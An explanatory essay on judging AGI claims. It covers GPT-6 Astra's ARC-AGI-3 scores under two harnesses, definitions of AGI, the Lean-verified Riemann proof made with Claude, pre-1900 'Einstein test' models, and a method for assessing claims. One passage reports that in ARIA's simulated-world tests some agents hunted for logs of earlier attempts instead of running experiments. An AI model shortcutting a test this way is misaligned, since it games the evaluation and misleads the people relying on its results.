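When the test was released in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A system could score about that much by matching people on the first level of a handful of games and solving nothing else. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that less than six months later, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter.

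With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Astra's scores depended far more on the harness than on how much reasoning its settings allowed:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
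|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI and ARC Prize emphasise different scores. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" the test at 99.9%. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. ARC Prize now reports both scores with labels.

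The higher score seems more relevant for comparing Astra with people. Someone playing a game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, and the adapter gives the model something similar without giving it any information about the games. The foundation originally refused to use harnesses for official scores because a real AGI wouldn't need help designed for a particular task, but the adapter isn't designed for these games. The lower score is still useful for judging how well Astra can decide what is worth writing down.

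With the adapter and the maximum setting, Astra learned the games more efficiently than people did, as measured by the number of actions it took. It took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even once they could solve the games.

The result depends on which resources the test counts. Astra's best run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The score also leaves out any practice before the test. OpenAI could have trained Astra on many similar games, in which case much of the learning would have happened beforehand. There is no public evidence that it did, but the scores can't rule it out.

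ARC Prize calls Astra a step-function change but doesn't call it AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and a player can always find out whether it has won, which is true of little outside games. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test measures only one part of general intelligence, and that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test.

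### Other ways to define AGI

The week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, compared the model with tests that researchers had already proposed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found no generally accepted test. Older proposals include making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, earning a university degree as a student, and doing the jobs people are paid to do. More recent ones differ mainly in what they count as general:

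| Proposal | What a system has to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's definition | Learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | Whether success in games carries over to other skills |
| *Levels of AGI*, from Google DeepMind researchers (2023) | Reach a stated level of performance across a wide range of tasks | Which tasks to include |
| *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | Match a well-educated adult in ten broad mental abilities | Whether the abilities work together on a real job |
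| Marcus and Brundage's tasks (2024) | Do at least eight of ten very different things | Whether most people could pass |

*Levels of AGI* separates breadth from performance. Its "competent" level requires a system to do as well as the median skilled adult, and higher levels require it to outperform a larger share of skilled adults. A system can therefore be general but still weak, as Agüera y Arcas says the first language models were.

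Hendrycks and colleagues take their ten abilities from psychologists' research on human intelligence and weight them equally. GPT-5 scored 57% overall but zero for storing new long-term memories. An overall score can hide a gap like this, which matters a great deal for judging whether a system can keep learning. Psychologists chose these abilities to describe people, and people who are strong in one tend to be strong in the others. The last section gave reasons to doubt that this is true of machines.

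Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, chose tasks that have little in common, such as following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery and converting mathematical proofs written for people into a form that software can check. Anthropic reports that Claude converted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The task requires a system to convert arbitrary proofs, however, and this was a single famous one that had already been discovered. A person could also pass every reasonable test of understanding without having done anything like this or won a Nobel prize.

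Astra's results are uneven. The AGI Society lists scores, reported by OpenAI, of 72.6% on a test of using a computer and 41.4% on a test of automating work. These scores can't be compared directly with its near-perfect score on the games because the tests differ in difficulty. They do show why people with broad and narrow definitions of AGI could disagree about whether the same model qualifies.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

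Another possible sign of human-level understanding is discovering something nobody knew. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann hypothesised that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard estimate of the number of primes below a million is about 130 higher than the true count of 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate for primes up to *x* never grows much faster than √*x*.

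Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how the two worked, based on a four-page statement by the mathematician, Alpöge. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar result in a simpler setting. That proof depended on a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. By his own account, Alpöge replaced this tool with a chain of transformations, and Claude supplied the right length for the chain. International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) gives that length as the square root of a quantity *X* in the argument.

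The work took about six weeks. It began on October 6, and the main breakthrough came on November 15 after several approaches, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, taken from a machine-written summary, might make no sense.

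The machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, so instead of an ordinary paper he released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program at the core of Lean checks that each step follows from earlier steps and accepted rules. It rejects any proof with a gap, regardless of the proof's length or author.

The program can't check whether the statement at the top of the file is the famous problem. An author might define the function wrongly, or add an assumption that contains the conclusion. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, therefore checked that the code proves the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a widely used library of formal mathematics. He found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard assumptions. He also ran independently written checkers, which accepted the proof.

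A day after the release, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a wrong argument. Anthropic had a financial interest in good news, having gone public the day before Alpöge's announcement, but this doesn't weaken the case for the proof because anyone can run the checks. However, no checker can confirm Alpöge's account of who had which idea, and he didn't say which version of Claude he used.

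Mathematicians still had to find out why the hypothesis is true. Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* reported on November 21 that nobody yet understood how the proof worked. Within a week, Luke Sernau and collaborators had produced a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original, and readable explanations had started to appear, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as open. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

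In the same article, Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, says that a correct and understood proof would link branches of mathematics like "a Rosetta Stone". A correct proof that nobody understands can't do that. The proof shows that Claude helped to find a long chain of valid steps that no person had found, but not whether Claude understands it. To test its understanding, mathematicians could ask Claude to explain the central idea in a page, say which step would fail if they weakened an assumption, and use the method on a different problem.

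### Who supplied what

The four inputs divide the credit for the proof more precisely than asking whether a person or a machine found it:

| Input | From people | From Claude or from software |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Mathematics that people had written down, including Stepanov's idea; Alpöge's own expertise | New intermediate results, some in areas Alpöge hasn't mastered |
| Tasks | Riemann's question; Alpöge's decision to work on it and his choice of direction | Problems within the argument, such as how long the chain should be |
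| Feedback | Alpöge's judgement of what looked promising; the rules of Lean, which people wrote | Lean's verdict on each formal step |
| Learning method | Anthropic's training of Claude | No reported contribution |

Claude contributed most to the first row. It could have copied Stepanov's idea from its training text, but that text contained no finished proof to copy. People had prepared the feedback in advance, so Lean could check whether Claude's steps were valid without anyone reading them, much as the rules of Go determine the winner in self-play. But Lean doesn't show which valid steps bring a proof closer, and Alpöge helped identify those.

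People supplied the most important task, but in August Claude had gone slightly further by itself. After a request from Anthropic's staff, an unreleased version of Claude didn't prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it raised a known lower bound in a related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Claude offered to write a paper about the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Anthropic said at the time that it didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

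Other discoveries in 2026 had less reliable feedback. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes a problem about gluons, the particles that help hold atomic nuclei together. The physicist Andrew Strominger chose this problem, which his collaborators had been unable to solve but which he could state clearly. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. Four physicists then took a week to break down the solution, check the calculations by hand and write the paper.

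In November another physicist, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, published an 83-page theory of quantum gravity he developed with GPT-6 Astra. He claims that it reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes. But IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim found problems he attributed to the AI and that the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the work a "publicity stunt". Software might one day confirm the calculations, but observations would be needed to show that gravity works this way.

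Proving the Riemann hypothesis meant finding a new method to reach a known goal. Zahavy's argument that language models can't make Einstein's leap is about choosing the goal. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that they could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's starting assumptions. But the only known conflict between Newton's physics and the data was a small oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an unseen planet. A system that only tried to reduce its errors might also have blamed an unseen planet. The Riemann proof shows that a model can help invent a method nobody had supplied, but it doesn't refute Zahavy's argument.

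### Models that have read nothing recent

One way to test for such a leap would be to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed this "Einstein test" in early 2026, with general relativity as the usual example. According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that Einstein was far above the ordinary human level, so a system that passed would be superintelligent. Musk's point does mean that failing the test wouldn't show that a system falls short of human understanding, since nearly everyone alive in 1911 also failed to discover general relativity, but passing could still be strong evidence.

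In a project called Machina Mirabilis, Michael Hla trained a model named GPT-1900 on about 22 billion tokens of text, most of it written before 1900. He then used reinforcement learning to make it reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as light knocking electrons out of metal. One version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, and a later version did better, according to the v6 description. But Monitor.hr's *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina* reports that the project didn't get a model to discover relativity or quantum physics by itself.

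Even a success would have needed careful interpretation, because Hla knew which observations had turned out to matter. Physicists in 1900 faced many puzzling results, most of which didn't lead to a revolution. Choosing the important ones gives the model part of the answer, even if the researchers never mention a modern theory.

A failure isn't strong evidence either. GPT-1900 has only about 3 billion weights. Talkie has 13 billion and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). *Chronologic* (2026) tested how well models represent the past, and on its knowledge questions the two versions of Talkie scored 20 and 23, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98. A model that knows so little even about its own period might miss relativity because it is weak, not because no language model could find it. It would also be hard to build a model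 with an early cutoff that is as capable as current ones, because people have written much more since 1931 than researchers can easily collect from before.

It is also hard to prove that the training data contains nothing recent. A scanned edition of an old book may include a modern preface, and a library may have recorded the wrong date. Hla's standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900, so he also trained a stricter version, described in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*.

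We can't simply ask a model when its knowledge ends. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) measured how well a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff in 1840 predicted histories that scholars had compiled later. Its predictions worsened gradually, starting before the cutoff, when a clean and visible cutoff should have made them suddenly worse for events after 1840. This was partly because the court chronicles that dominate the training text for that period end in 1820. Models with other cutoffs showed a similar rise in error. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to test for leaks, and notes that even a correct answer about an event before the cutoff could have come from a modern account of it.

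Researchers can avoid some of these problems by inventing the rules that a system has to discover. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, describes tests in which AI agents run experiments in simulated worlds with hidden rules. No book contains these rules, so a model can't have memorised them. But in early runs, some agents looked for logs of previous attempts when they could have worked out the rules from new experiments. People also designed the rules, so success would show that a system can discover rules, but not that it can discover something no person has imagined.

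*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates real discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms, which makes it harder for a model to recognise the question and recall the answer. A model that had learned the solution might still recognise the structure of the problem.

### Judging a claim

An assessor could judge whether a system has reached human-level understanding from its own resources by combining several imperfect tests, in a process that starts before anyone sees the results. At every step, the assessor might accept a system that should fail (a false positive) or reject one that should pass (a false negative).

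The assessor should first fix the definition, the tests and the pass mark, and specify which system is making the attempt. In September, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about fluids within days of the claims about Astra. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model had produced the argument, while Astra had only helped formalise and check it. Crediting Astra with both jobs would be a false positive, because no single system had done everything on the list.

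A fixed test can also be wrong. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that a Yale-led team reviewed 250 model answers marked wrong on physics tests and found only 12 genuine physics errors. The rest came from faulty questions, reference answers or grading. One model's score on a difficult test rose from about 32% to 94% after the researchers removed the flawed questions and allowed four attempts. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but an assessor who had set the pass mark at 80% might have rejected a system that deserved to pass. A definition fixed in advance should therefore allow errors to be corrected, provided that the people who decide what counts as an error don't know which system benefits.

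A system can also do well on a test because of prior exposure to similar problems. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 on an earlier set of grid puzzles, the model's reasoning matched numbers to colours using the test's own code, such as 3 for green, which nobody had told it. The foundation concluded that the model had seen a lot of similar data. It also explains how a company could produce millions of similar puzzles by having a model write new ones, solve them, keep the solutions that software confirms and train on them. A private test would contain none of the same puzzles, but a model trained this way could do well on it without learning much during the test.

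An assessor can also be too strict about exposure. Claude had presumably read about Stepanov's proof before it worked on the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who rejected its contribution for that reason would have to reject Alpöge's too, since he started from the same proof. The assessor needs to rule out exposure to the answer and to close copies of the task, but not to knowledge any human expert would have.

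The record of human help should cover everything people did, including choosing the problem, designing the harness and any failed attempts they did not announce. ARC Prize found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game alone and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. The harness contained strategies that happened to suit that game, and on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. If the record had listed only the model's name and the 97.1%, a reader would have credited the model with work that people had done.

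However, a system that received a lot of help may still have understood something. A doctoral student's supervisor may choose the topic, suggest the method and point out mistakes, yet the student may be the only person who fully understands the result. Rejecting every system that had received advice would therefore produce false negatives. It matters more whether people supplied the step that made the problem solvable, and whether the system could use that step in ways they hadn't explained.

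Next, the assessor should rerun the work with one input missing at a time. With the Riemann proof, this could mean giving another copy of Claude the problem without Alpöge's direction, or with his direction but without Lean. Removing knowledge is harder. Researchers can't reliably erase it from a trained model, so they would have to train a new one without it. If the work fails without a particular input, the system probably depended on that input, but a long search can also fail by bad luck, so the assessor should repeat each version several times.

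A system may seem to manage without human feedback when it has only stopped detecting its mistakes. VentureBeat reports that in November, Anthropic released a machine-checked proof about the difficulty of certain algebraic calculations, but that "only AI readers" had judged whether the formal statement matched the real problem. If those readers shared a misunderstanding with the model that wrote the statement, the proof would still pass the machine check but would prove the wrong thing. An assessor who counted finished proofs would then wrongly conclude that people were no longer necessary. To catch such errors, someone outside the process has to check a sample of its work.

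The opposite error is to remove something that belongs to the system and call it outside help. Astra's score falls from 99.9% to 62.7% when the harness doesn't preserve its reasoning. A person who had to play with no memory except their own written notes would also do worse, and we wouldn't count their memory as outside help.

Finally, the assessor should test whether what the system learned lasts and whether it carries over to new problems. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that people had made. It will get the same score in a year, even though it understands nothing about the games, but it would probably fail if one wall were moved. A less obvious false positive is a system that succeeds on "new" problems that all resemble its training material, so the assessor should let someone who knows that material choose problems unlike it.

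A good learner can fail a transfer test because it lacks an unrelated skill. A system that had only received text might understand how levers work but be unable to use a crowbar through a robot arm, because it had never controlled such an arm. The new task should require the same understanding but no unrelated skills.

Retention is difficult to judge because people forget. A mathematician who understood a proof ten years ago may be unable to reproduce it, but she can usually work it out again in an afternoon, while a newcomer might need months. A system should also get the chance to relearn, so the assessor could give it a short refresher and compare how quickly it relearns the subject with how quickly an otherwise identical copy learns it for the first time.
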